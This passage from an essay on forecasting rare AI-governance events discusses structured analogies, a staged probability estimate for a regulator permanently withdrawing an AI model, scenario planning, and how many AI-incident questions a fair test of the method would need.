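Goodwin and Wright consider the shortage of comparable cases a basic limit of forecasting from the past. A comparison class is a sample of past events, and a small one will probably contain no extreme events. They say structured analogies make the best use of the available cases and reduce bias in which ones people recall. But they think the method may distract forecasters from events unlike those cases, and that it doesn't correct a badly chosen question. Other methods have similar trouble, since experts get no feedback on events that never happen and a prediction market can't price an event until someone thinks of it.

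Their most useful suggestion for analogues is to split a rare event into stages that have happened before. For example, no government has permanently withdrawn a leading AI model from the market after a fatal accident. The percentages below are illustrative, and each assumes the previous stages have occurred.

| Stage | Possible precedents | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator orders a temporary halt | Aircraft groundings, drug suspensions | 50% |
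| The regulator is still unsatisfied after a year | The Boeing 737 MAX, grounded for 20 months in the US, and the Boeing 787, grounded for about three | 20% |
| The order survives in court | Challenges to emergency orders, such as the 2010 halt to deepwater drilling, which a judge blocked | 70% |
| The regulator makes the withdrawal permanent | Drugs and devices that never returned to sale | 50% |
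| All four | None | 3.5% |

Each stage has a longer record than the whole event, and a reader who disagrees can say which number is wrong. However, small errors compound, so shifting every stage's probability down or up by ten percentage points changes the forecast to about 1% or 9%. The forecast also depends on choosing the right stages. This table leaves out, for example, the possibility that a company itself withdraws the model because its insurer refused to cover it.

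When no one can break an outcome into familiar stages, describing scenarios is more honest than giving a probability. A scenario describes how something could happen, without estimating how likely it is. Goodwin and Wright suggest starting from the worst result an organisation could suffer and working backwards to events that might plausibly cause it. An AI regulator could use this method to find out which emergency powers it lacks.

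Scenario planning can also miss crises. A few months before the American subprime crisis, one of the two researchers led a scenario exercise for the mortgage directors of a large European bank. The directors recognised none of the factors that could lead to such a crisis, and the bank was considering more subprime lending. Goodwin and Wright recommend inviting outsiders who disagree with the organisation's assumptions, though they admit that this might not have helped the bank. They found only one study of whether scenario planning improves company performance. It was based on 47 questionnaires, which they considered too few to support any conclusion. As an alternative, they describe preparing for surprises of any kind with insurance, spare capacity and plans that are easy to change.

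### How large a proper test would be

The shortage of cases affects tests of the method as well as individual forecasts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as large as the one in the conflict trial (46% against 32%), with a two-sided test at the 5% level, a researcher would need about

7.85 × (0.46 × 0.54 + 0.32 × 0.68) / (0.46 − 0.32)²

forecasts per method. This comes to 187, and a slightly more exact formula gives 190. The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level.

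| Accuracy to distinguish | Independent forecasts per method |
|---|---|
| 46% and 32%, as published | 190 |
| 43% and 32%, keeping experts in the group they started in | 300 |
| 39% and 32%, half the published gap | 730 |

Green and Armstrong had about 100 forecasts per method, but for only eight conflicts. Forecasts of the same conflict tend to be right or wrong together, so they contain much less information than the same number of forecasts on separate questions. A new test would be more efficient if it used both methods on every question. If exactly one of the two methods were right on 30% of the questions, about 120 questions would be enough to detect the published gap in accuracy.

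AI incidents could supply that many. The AI Incident Database added 466 incident IDs in the year to July 2026, and for each new incident a researcher could ask whether the company will restrict the product within 60 days, or whether a regulator will open an inquiry within 90. The test should cover many kinds of incident, because a single category may supply too few questions. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up about 12% of *RiskNet* (2026), a large dataset of AI incidents from the news. If the AI Incident Database has a similar mix, a test limited to that category would have about 55 questions a year. Clusters such as the 15 incidents from Kosovo should count as one question or very few.

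Serious software flaws, lawsuits against AI companies and AI bills in American state legislatures could also provide enough questions. Most bills fail, so a researcher should score the forecast probabilities for bills rather than count correct answers.

Treaties, pauses by leading laboratories and federal laws after deadly AI accidents are far too rare to test the method on. Even the ten disasters and scandals in the statute example took place over 81 years. Researchers would have to test the method on other industries instead. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that forecasting incidents is established practice in other safety-critical fields, while the analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage. Several hundred questions about aircraft groundings and drug recalls could show whether structured analogies improve forecasts of what regulators do. They would be much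 weaker evidence about whether analogies improve forecasts of a treaty between the United States and China, because a regulator can ground an aircraft without a rival's consent.
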